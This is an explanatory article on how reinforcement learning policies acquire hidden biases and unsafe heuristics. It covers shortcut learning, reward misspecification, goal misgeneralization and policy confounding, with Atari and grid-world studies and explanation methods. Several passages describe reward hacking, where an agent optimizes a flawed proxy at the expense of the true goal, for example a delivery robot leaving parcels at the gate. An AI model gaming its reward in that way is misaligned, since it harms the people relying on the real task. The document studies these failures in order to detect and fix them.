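# Hidden biases and unsafe heuristics in reinforcement learning policies: how reward design produces them and what explanation methods reveal

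## How a policy is trained, and what counts as a hidden bias

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a warehouse or a conversation, and receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists successes of reinforcement learning, including superhuman play at Go and poker, control of the plasma in fusion reactors, and the mathematics and coding skills of large language models.

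This training produces a policy, the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and people cannot read the rule directly from its weights. A policy can perform perfectly in training for reasons its designers never intended. It may respond to a cue that merely happened to accompany the right action, or follow a rule of thumb that becomes dangerous once conditions change. Researchers have developed explanation methods, which produce human-readable accounts of why a policy acts as it does, partly to find such faults. How well these methods work depends a good deal on how the fault arose, so this section describes the training process first.

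### States, actions and return

The standard formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it by six parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution I over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Often the agent observes only part of the state. For example, an Atari-playing agent sees the screen but not the console's memory. A policy can only learn to use cues that appear in its observations.

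One run from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An exercise in Bista (2026), *Reinforcement Learning*, has an agent collect rewards of 2, 0 and 5 over three steps with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The return is 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.25. Suppose another course of action brings a reward of 3 immediately and nothing afterwards. Its return is 3 at any discount factor, so the first course is better. Lowering γ to 0.4 reduces the first course's return to 2.8, which makes the second course better. The better course changes even though the rewards stay the same, so the discount factor is as much a part of the designers' instructions as the reward function.

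The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its expected return, averaged over the chance events in the environment and any randomness in the policy. Training searches for a policy with high J.

### How reward changes the network

Value-based methods learn to predict return and then act on the predictions. The best-known is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained to play seven Atari games from raw pixels. For each possible action a the network outputs a number Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from taking that action in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. The algorithm compares this estimate with a target,

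r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward that actually arrived plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state s′. It then shifts the weights to shrink the squared gap. The agent takes the action with the highest Q, apart from an occasional random move for the sake of exploration. One detail of the paper matters here. To keep learning stable across games, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward during training with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and they noted that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. The number the network learned from was not quite the game's score.

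Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The standard example is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO runs the current policy and estimates an advantage Â for each action taken, which is how much better the outcome was than expected from that state. It then moves the weights along the average of ∇ log π(a | s) · Â, so that actions with positive advantage become more probable and actions with negative advantage less so. Because unrestricted updates can wreck the policy, PPO also removes any incentive to push the ratio between an action's new and old probability outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, in a single round.

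The two algorithms also learn from different data. PPO is on-policy, which means that it collects a new dataset with the current policy at each iteration (*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2024). DQN trains on random samples from a replay memory, which held the last million frames in the Atari work, so a batch mixes recent behaviour with that of earlier versions of the policy. Mnih and colleagues use replay because on-policy learning can trap the agent in a feedback loop. If moving left currently looks best, for example, new data will come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. Replay reduces this risk, but it cannot provide data about situations that no version of the policy ever entered.

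In both cases, the policy's only training signal is a single number, the reward. If several features are in view when a reward arrives, the number doesn't indicate which one was the reason for it.

### Four faults that can look alike

The intended goal of a hypothetical delivery robot is to leave each parcel at the front door of the right house. The robot trains in simulated streets and scores well, but when it goes into service in a new town, customers complain that their parcels are being left at the garden gate.

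One possible cause is a shortcut. Suppose every front door in the simulator had a blue mailbox next to it, and the network learned to release parcels at blue mailboxes. In the new town the mailboxes stand at the gate, so the network releases parcels there. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons by position alone, because the stars in the training data always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner.

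Another fault is reward misspecification, which means the reward itself is wrong. For example, the engineers might have written a reward function that counts a delivery as complete when the parcel comes to rest within ten metres of the address. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy reward as misspecified if it doesn't rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. Customers prefer a parcel left at the door to one left at the gate, but this function counts both as complete. The fault is in the function before any robot trains on it.

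Optimizing a misspecified reward can lead to reward hacking. A delivery robot that stops at the gate saves half a minute per house, so its measured return goes up while more parcels get stolen. Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy "hackable" if it ranks at least one pair of policies the opposite way from the true reward. A misspecified reward does not always lead to hacking, since a robot that never tries stopping at the gate will keep delivering to the door. Dharna and colleagues also distinguish cases where the agent games the reward from cases where it breaks a constraint that the designers took for granted. If the simulator lets parcels pass through solid fences and the robot learns to push them through, the simulator needs repair, and the reward may too.

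Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, even though the reward in training was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that the policy remains competent. Our robot steers round dogs, waits at crossings and brings every parcel undamaged to the nearest blue mailbox. If snow covered the pavement and the robot spun on the spot, that would be a failure of capability. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward came from reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

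Shortcuts and goal misgeneralization overlap. In the robot's case, the mailbox rule is the shortcut, and taking parcels to mailboxes is the misgeneralized goal it produces. A robot that recognized kerbs by their yellow paint would also be using a shortcut, but it would not be pursuing a goal when it fell off an unpainted one. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and the definition that Shah and colleagues use does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire one. The concept of goal misgeneralization is also slightly imprecise. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the formal definition by Langosco and colleagues specifies what it means to act in a goal-directed way but not how low the reward must fall.

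The distinctions matter because the repairs differ, even though the customer finds the parcel at the gate either way. If the mailbox is to blame, the engineers should vary the training streets. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rewriting the reward would achieve little, because it was already right. If the ten-metre rule is to blame, the robot will still stop at the gate wherever the engineers move the mailboxes. Improving the agent's capabilities, a normal remedy for poor generalization, can make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of the world. If it is planning towards the wrong goal, a better model lets it reach that goal more efficiently.

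Another cause is too little exploration, which Jueng (2026) demonstrates in *Q-Learning Lab*. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with a goal worth +10, a small penalty for each step and two pits that end the episode. When a student changes the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to +5, the agent starts entering the pits. The best policy under the edited reward still heads for the goal, because with γ = 0.95 the walk to the goal is worth 6.38 from the starting square and the nearest pit only about 4.00, but the agent has not explored enough to find this out. If the pit reward is raised to +20, the pit is worth about 16.9 and entering it is optimal. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires a comparison with the optimal policy. A computer can work out that policy exactly for 25 squares, but nobody can do so for a delivery robot in a real town, so investigators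 have to examine the trained policy itself.

### Why average return does not reveal the reason

Researchers normally measure a policy by its average return over episodes with random starting conditions, as *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. That is a measure of results. How much it leaves out is visible in a formula that Skalse and colleagues use,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

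where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s, and the sum runs over all states and actions. Where the policy never goes, F is zero, and whatever it would have done there has no effect on J. A robot that reads house numbers and a robot that follows mailboxes make the same moves in every training street, so they have the same F and exactly the same score. Harm for which R has no term also drops out, however often it occurs. Stolen parcels cost the ten-metre robot nothing.

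Testing on new streets from the same simulator does not reveal whether the policy relies on the mailbox, because the correlation is present there too. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that test data from the training distribution cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Shah and colleagues add that which of the equally good rules a network learns depends on its inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance factors such as the random initial weights. Two training runs with the same code and the same score may therefore produce policies that behave differently only after deployment.

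This also happens outside toy examples. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found high-scoring agents for the video game Pong that could not catch the ball once the opponent was hidden. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports language-model agents that choose tools by superficial cues in the prompt.

A hidden bias is a systematic dependence on some feature, or a preference for some behaviour, that the training score does not show. An unsafe heuristic is a rule of thumb that earns reward in training but can cause harm, either because conditions change or because the reward did not include a penalty for the harm. For example, a robot trained in a simulation where pedestrians always obey the traffic lights may learn to cross when they cross. This rule works in the simulation but is dangerous in most cities, where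 some pedestrians cross against the lights.

### What an explanation can be about

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions, or the policy. An explanation of one of the robot's actions might identify the part of the camera image that led it to release a parcel at number 14. An explanation of its policy might be a set of rules covering every release, or a selection of revealing episodes.

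The reward function can need explaining too, particularly when it is a network trained on human judgements. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined learned rewards with saliency methods, which highlight the inputs that most affect an output. They found that these rewards often relied on incidental aspects of the environment, and that the highlights often tracked irrelevant changes in reward. The second finding led them to suggest that explaining rewards may take quite different methods from explaining policies.

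What an auditor chooses to explain limits what they can find. Even a perfect explanation of the mailbox robot's reward would reveal no fault. An accurate explanation of the ten-metre robot's policy would show that it releases parcels near the address, but someone would still have to recognise that as a fault.

Methods also differ in when they make a policy explainable. Post-hoc methods explain a finished policy, sometimes by training a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the original. Intrinsic methods make the policy itself readable, so that the tree controls the robot directly. A surrogate may match the original on ordinary streets but depart from it on strange ones. However, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that, for reward functions, interpretable representations can hurt performance, and gives this as its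 reason for using a post-hoc method.

### What a faithful explanation must do

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would indicate a correct answer, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanations should not be used to test faithfulness.

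They are rightly just as strict about models that are supposedly readable by construction. A decision tree for the robot might contain the line "if at front door, release parcel". If the detector that supplies the "front door" signal actually responds to blue mailboxes, the tree is easy to read but gives the wrong condition for releasing the parcel.

A faithful explanation of a policy's action must identify what actually determines that action. An intervention test can check this by changing one factor, holding the rest fixed and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For example, if the explanation is that a robot released a parcel because the house number matched, the test is to change the number plate so that it no longer matches and leave the mailbox alone. If the robot still releases the parcel, the explanation is wrong, however sensible it sounded.

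Researchers test whether explanations are faithful in several ways. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common test is to remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls; removing unimportant ones should make little difference. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether reading the explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on slightly altered inputs. For robots and vehicles that produce written reasoning as they act, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes mechanistic faithfulness, which can be tested only by intervening on the computation's intermediate steps, from behavioural faithfulness, which observers can assess from the recorded reasoning and actions alone.

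These tests rest on different assumptions and need not agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with results that vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg would not expect an explanation to pass every test, because it simplifies the model and so will disagree with it on some input. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. For the delivery robot, the inputs that matter are streets where the mailbox and the front door are in different places, because the true and false explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere else.

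## Shortcuts that score as well as the intended rule

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and wins a point when the ball gets past the other paddle. The first to 21 points wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. The intended rule is to watch the ball and move the paddle to meet it. An agent that scores well but cannot catch the ball when its opponent is hidden must be using another rule, which Delfosse and colleagues identified.

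### Steering by the opponent's paddle

The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball's vertical position with a small delay. The researchers let a randomly acting agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line relates two quantities, was 99.6%, so an agent that lines its paddle up with the opponent's will nearly always be level with the ball. The opponent's paddle may even be the steadier cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

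Researchers had been training agents on Pong for about a decade without noticing this shortcut, partly because the usual explanations looked fine. The importance maps produced by saliency methods highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects one would expect to matter to a player trying to get the ball past the opponent.

The clue came from a different kind of agent, which computes named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and chooses moves from them with a decision tree that people can read. In the game state that the researchers examined, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball. This led the researchers to study how the opponent moves.

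They then tested the idea by making the opponent invisible. It still played, and the ball behaved as before. Decision-tree agents, ordinary deep networks trained with PPO and several DQN agents, all trained on the normal game, dropped to about the level of random play, which loses normal Pong by 20.7 points on average. The importance maps had correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but such maps show which pixels matter, not how the policy uses them. The same map could come from a policy that aims the ball past the opponent or one that copies the opponent's position.

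To repair the agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects it received, dropped some inputs that Pong does not need, such as colours, and retrained it. The new agent could play both normal Pong and the version with an invisible opponent, so seeing the opponent's paddle had never been necessary. On normal Pong it won by 17.5 points on average, compared with 17.2 for the agent that could see the opponent. The spread between runs was nearly 2 points, so the scores could not be used to tell which agent relied on the ball.

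A second repair left the opponent in view and added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball. A randomly acting agent needs about 2,230 steps to win a point in Pong. With the extra reward, a new agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps, and the trained agent no longer relied on the opponent. This is a partial exception to the rule that shortcuts should be fixed by changing the training situations, not the reward. The original reward was correct but too rare to give the agent much reason to rely on the ball rather than the opponent, whereas the added reward depended directly on the ball's position.

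Deleting a cue from an agent's inputs is less effective when the agent learns from recordings of another player who could see the cue, because that player's moves still depend on it. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this situation in 12 Atari games. Its Pong demonstrator, a strong agent of a different design, constantly checks the opponent's paddle and the scoreboard, although it needs neither to win. The experimenters hid such areas from the learner. A version of DQN that allows for hidden causes of the demonstrator's moves beat the standard versions in all 12 games.

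### Making the games easier

Pong might be an unusual case. Testing this requires versions of other games in which a suspected cue no longer goes along with the right action, but the Atari games' source code is not openly available. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead creates variations by editing the console's memory while the game runs. This requires working out which memory cells to change. Pong, for example, stores the opponent's position in two cells. Changing one moves the paddle, but changing the other has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. The first release of HackAtari offered 50 variations on 16 games.

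One of them, Lazy Enemy Pong, is a sharper test than the invisible opponent. While the ball is heading for the agent, the opponent's paddle stays where it last hit the ball. It moves normally again once the agent has returned the ball. Everything on the screen looks familiar, but the opponent's paddle no longer indicates where the ball is when the agent has to hit it. PPO agents that beat the normal opponent by 16.0 points lost to the lazy one by 12.6.

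*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 15 games and several training algorithms. It focused on variations that make a game simpler, because a lower score on a harder game means little when people do worse on harder games too. If the game becomes easier, an agent that has learned the intended rule should do at least as well as before. In the 2024 results for Frostbite, a game of jumping between drifting ice blocks, people's average score rose from 4,916 to 29,360 when the blocks stood still, while the PPO agents' score fell from 313 to 265.

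The 2025 comparison used data from 128 of the 160 people recruited. People coped with the simplified games, but the deep networks mostly did not. Even the best of them, trained with IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of the game in parallel, lost more than 50% of its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels held up better. The decision-tree type from the Pong work lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, but 30% or more on the other six. A list of objects does not guarantee that an agent avoids shortcuts, because the list can include the object a shortcut relies on, as it did with the opponent's paddle in the original Pong case.

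The new Pong results also show how badly the score can mislead someone choosing between agents. On the normal game, PPO won by 18 points and IMPALA by 9, so anyone choosing by score would have picked PPO. Against the lazy opponent, PPO lost by 15 points, while IMPALA still won by 6. IMPALA seems to have depended far less on the opponent's paddle.

### Is every such failure a shortcut?

The 2025 paper also considers the objection that an agent failing on a changed game may just be bad at adapting. A trained policy's weights are fixed during the test, so if the change produces situations the network has never encountered, its output may be close to noise. In that case, the failure would not show that the agent had been following a false cue all along. The human results do not answer this objection, because people can work out a new situation as they play and have a lifetime's practice with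 moving objects.

A useful check is to train the same algorithm on the variation itself. The 2024 paper did this with PPO, and it also had at least three people play each game:

| Variation | PPO trained on the original, tested on the original | PPO trained on the original, tested on the variation | PPO trained and tested on the variation | People, original → variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
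| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

The falls to zero in the Kangaroo and Donkey Kong rows are weak evidence of a shortcut, because PPO scored zero even when it trained on the variation. With the enemies or barrels gone, the points come from reaching the end of the level. The agents never got that far in training, so they were never rewarded for it and lack the skill. The Boxing result is also doubtful. People got worse too when an arm was removed, so the change does not simplify the game.

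The evidence from Pong is much more convincing. PPO learns to beat the lazy opponent by 18.1 points if it trains against it, so the failure comes from what the agent learned in the normal game, not from any difficulty in the new one. People played both versions poorly, so the Pong result does not depend on human skill. Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, gives a milder result of the same kind. The score fell by about a fifth when every car was painted the same colour, even though this does not affect when it is safe to cross. The policy must have depended on colour somehow, but the score alone is not enough to tell whether it used colour to judge a car's speed or failed to recognise some of the cars.

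The Ms. Pac-Man agents had apparently memorized a route through one maze. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on how the term is defined. A designer who wanted the agents to learn to navigate would call it the wrong rule, but no single cue in the picture had stopped indicating the right action.

So the objection holds for only some of the drops. For the invisible and lazy opponents, the researchers already had a specific cue in mind, changed it, and then showed that an agent without access to it played as well as ever. Few of the other games have been tested this way. The count of 10 games in 15 is good evidence that high Atari scores often fail to carry over to easier versions of the same game, but it is only an upper limit on how many of those drops come from shortcuts.

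### The coin and the cheese

Researchers had moved cues away from rewards before HackAtari. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, and the agent still ran to the end of the level. It had trained on randomly generated levels with many different platforms and obstacles, so it learned to get through unfamiliar levels. But the coin was always in the same place during training, so the agent did not learn to look for it.

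The researchers compared how often the agent missed the coin with how often a hypothetical policy that could not see the coin would miss it. Such a policy would still sometimes bump into the coin on its way to the end. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this policy would, so the coin had a little influence on its behavior.

An agent that runs to the end of the level could still have learned either to move right or to head for the tall wall there. To separate these, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which fits "move right". PPO also trains a critic, which estimates the expected return and so helps determine which actions get reinforced. The critic's values were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had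 learned different proxies from the same rewards in the same levels.

A second experiment put a mouse in a maze with cheese always in the upper right corner. When the cheese moved, the mouse still went to the corner. To test how unreliable the corner had to become before the mouse dropped this habit, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

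A variant of the maze experiment had no location cue. The mouse trained to reach a yellow line, then at test time chose between a red line and a yellow gem. It took the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not distinguished colour from shape as the goal, so whether this was a mistake depends on which one the designers intended.

### One level in a hundred

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A level is one set-up of the environment, such as a maze with the mouse and the cheese in given places. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing,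 and so is a maze where the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, because a mouse heading for the corner will collect it anyway.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. Suppose a mouse that always heads for the corner earns the full return of 1 on all other levels and 0 on these. Its average return is

J = (1 − α) · 1 + α · 0 = 1 − α.

At α = 1%, the policy scores 0.99, and the mouse fails in about 10 of every 1,000 episodes. If 90% of levels are distinguishing after deployment, the same policy scores 0.10.

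Ten extra failures in 1,000 episodes are hard to spot because policies also fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse both get stuck in 2% of levels. In 1,000 episodes, the first fails about 20 times and the second about 30. Chance alone shifts the difference between two such counts by about 7, so a gap of 10 is weak evidence that the mice follow different rules. An engineer who runs only 100 test episodes has a 37% chance of seeing no level that distinguishes the two rules.

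No training run finds exactly the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training stops within a tolerance ε of the best average return. Their first theorem shows that if α is no larger than ε and returns lie between 0 and 1, there is a policy that training could accept and that is optimal for the proxy in deployment. If a share β of the deployment levels is distinguishing, this policy falls short on the true goal by more than β × C. The theorem does not show that training will produce such a policy.

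In these experiments, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels often produced policies that pursued the proxy. The experiments used three grid-world tasks modeled on the older ones and varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from one in 100,000 to one in 10. In "Cheese in the Corner", training produced corner-seeking mice until α reached about 10%. The threshold was similar in "Keys and Chests", where only opening chests is rewarded but a mouse trained with few keys and many chests learns to collect keys for their own sake. In "Cheese on a Dish", where the proxy is to go to the dish, 1% was enough to prevent the problem. Evidently no single share is safe for every task, since the 2% that worked in CoinRun would have been too low in two of these three.

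### Looking for the levels where the policy does badly

If distinguishing levels are too rare, the natural remedy is to show the agent more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret to find such levels without needing to know what the proxy is. A policy's regret on a level is the best return any policy could get there minus the return it actually gets. The corner-seeking mouse has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when the cheese is reachable but somewhere else. An adversary that searches for levels with high regret will therefore find distinguishing levels.

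Low return would be a worse search target than regret. In a maze where walls seal off the cheese, every policy earns nothing, so an adversary searching for low return could spend all its time on such mazes. Regret is zero in these mazes because no policy could have done better.

Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case expected regret over all mixtures of levels an adversary could choose. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle play each one perfectly, so the lowest possible value is zero. If training gets within ε of zero, the policy's expected regret is at most ε on any mixture, including the one it meets in deployment. This bound, the second theorem, does not depend on the share α. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how imperfect the adversary is.

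Practical versions only approximate this. Of the two methods tested, robust prioritized level replay is simpler. It draws random levels, estimates the policy's regret on each, and stores those with the highest estimates for training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels and keeps the edits that produce high regret. In "Cheese in the Corner", every combination of method and regret estimate led the mouse to the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed at that share. ACCEL produced the intended behaviour in all three tasks at every α above zero, down to one level in 100,000, but only when the researchers supplied the exact regret.

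Replay can only repeat levels that have already appeared, so it cannot help if no distinguishing level ever does. The standard game of Pong comes close to this, because the opponent always follows the ball and α is practically zero. Creating a distinguishing game required editing the console's memory. ACCEL can sometimes create distinguishing levels through its own edits. When those edits could move the cheese out of the corner, it prevented the failure even at α = 0. This works only if the designers have chosen a set of edits that happens to break the right correlation. The edits used in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

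Regret is also hard to estimate. Outside a small grid, no one can compute the best possible return, so the practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level minus its current average. This works poorly in "Keys and Chests". The distinguishing levels have many keys and few chests, and an agent seldom gets a high return there by chance. The highest recorded return is therefore too low, which makes the estimated regret too low, and the adversary passes over the levels it should pick. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random training.

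Minimax regret does not need a diagnosis, unlike the Pong repair, which worked only once somebody had identified the opponent's paddle as the cause. It does need a simulator that can produce the distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a correct reward may not hold in practice, and designers are least likely to have checked the reward in rare levels.

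## How a policy's own habits create false correlations

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the designers built the false correlation into the levels before training began. A policy can also produce one by itself. As training goes on, an agent explores less and settles on a few routes through its environment. Along those routes, things with no necessary connection may always occur together. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding.

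One example is an office robot that fetches coffee from a machine and copies from a printer room. One route to the coffee machine goes through the printer room, but it is longer, so the robot never takes it. The robot has therefore only been in the printer room when somebody wanted copies. One day something blocks the usual corridor. The robot sets off for coffee by the longer route, enters the printer room and comes back with copies.

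Out-of-trajectory generalization is the ability to behave correctly on routes that the environment always allowed but the policy does not normally take. This is a weaker requirement than coping with a new environment, such as one with a wet floor, because the robot already knows the printer room well.

### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example in *Bad Habits* is a small grid maze with a starting cell on the left and two goals at the far end, one green and one purple. In the starting cell, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal of that colour, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its own location but sees the signal only at the start. Its network receives a stack of past observations, so it can still use the signal later.

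Early in training, the agent moves more or less at random. It may reach the far end by any route after either signal, so its location doesn't help predict which goal is correct, and the network has to use the remembered signal.

The agent then learns that short routes bring a higher return. Several routes are equally short, but suppose it settles on going up and along the top after a green signal, and down and along the bottom after a purple one. From the first step onwards, its location shows which signal it saw. The network can pick the goal from location alone and still get the full return, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. This works only because the two routes never overlap, since in a shared cell the agent would need the signal to know where to go next.

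To test for this habit, the researchers put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze that makes the agent slip from the upper route to the lower one, or from the lower to the upper. An agent that saw green is now on the lower route, where the signal had always been purple in its recent experience, so it continues to the purple goal and gets −1. If it slips in every episode, the location rule always picks the wrong goal, which is worse than choosing at random. Yet the agent could already cross between the routes in the original maze, so the ice doesn't take it anywhere it couldn't have reached before.

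### What a policy can afford to forget

Suau and colleagues make this precise with the idea of a state representation, Φ, which keeps some of the observed variables and discards the rest. In the maze, the full state s is the whole history of locations, signals and actions. A representation is Markov if, for every state and every action,

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a).

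The discarded variables would not help predict the reward or what comes next. The representation is minimal if no more variables can be discarded. The minimal representation for the maze consists of the original signal and the current location.

A π-Markov representation is easier to achieve because it has to meet the same conditions only in the states that the policy π visits and for the actions π takes there. For the agent with two fixed routes, location alone is enough from the first step onwards. An agent that never left the starting cell would need no variables.

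The difference between the two kinds of representation can be expressed with the do-operator from causal inference. Writing do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to x, as opposed to merely observing that X is x. Here, do(Φ(s)) fixes the variables that the representation keeps and then considers every state that shares those values, including states the policy never visits. A policy confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

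R(Φ(s), a; π) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a; π),

or if the corresponding probabilities for the next state differ. An agent that follows its two usual routes and turns up at the green goal always earns +1, because it must have seen a green signal. If someone instead places an agent at the green goal, the reward may be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

The central theorem is that if a π-Markov representation needs only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation, then π has confounded it. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there were no confounding. Location would then predict the same reward and next state whether the agent had walked to a cell or been placed there. These predictions would hold in every state, so location alone would be a Markov representation, not just a π-Markov one. But the minimal representation includes the signal because it determines whether the reward is +1 or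 −1, so location alone cannot be enough.

The theorem describes which information a policy could do without, but experiments are needed to show whether training makes a network discard it. Habits can also lead a policy to use variables that are irrelevant to the task. If an agent makes the same moves in every episode and can see a clock, its position can be inferred from the time, and the network can choose moves by the clock. Suau and colleagues interpret earlier findings this way, including agents that had come to rely on a game's timer or on clouds in the background.

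### Why a correct reward does not prevent the habit

The reward in the T-Maze is correct, because the agent receives −1 for reaching the wrong goal whichever route it takes. But training uses only the rewards the agent receives. Once it has settled on its two routes, it never arrives by the lower one after a green signal, so it never receives the −1 that would correct the habit.

The step penalty is also a reasonable part of the reward, but it worsens the problem by discouraging the detours on which location and signal disagree. In the mouse mazes, the level generator fixed the share of levels in which the true goal could be distinguished from the proxy. Here, the policy drives the share of informative episodes towards zero as it improves.

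### Experiments in three grid worlds

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents on the T-Maze and two other tasks, with 10 random seeds each. In one of these tasks, Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key near the beginning of a corridor and open a door at the end. Its current observation does not show whether it has the key. In training, it always starts at the left end, so it has the key by the time it gets near the door. In the test, it starts in the second-to-last cell without the key.

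The problem can also occur without memory, as in Diversion, where the agent observes the full state, its column and row. The best path stays in the top row, so the row never varies and the network can ignore it. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row.

On all three tasks, PPO's return in the modified version rose at first and then fell as the policy settled into one way of doing the task. The return in the original version stayed high, so it did not reveal the drop. An engineer who kept the final network for its high training score would have discarded an earlier one that handled detours better.

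To test whether the T-Maze agents had stopped using the signal, the researchers gave the network the same stack of observations twice, changing only the signal's colour, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the colour had almost no effect anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top right of the maze, where the agent chooses its goal. This effect was weaker by 30,000 steps and gone by 100,000, while the effect in the starting cell had grown. So the network first learned to use the signal to choose a goal, and later used it only to choose a route. This is good evidence that the agents fail on the ice because of a dropped variable. If the ice had merely confused them, the signal should still have had an effect in the top right of the ordinary maze.

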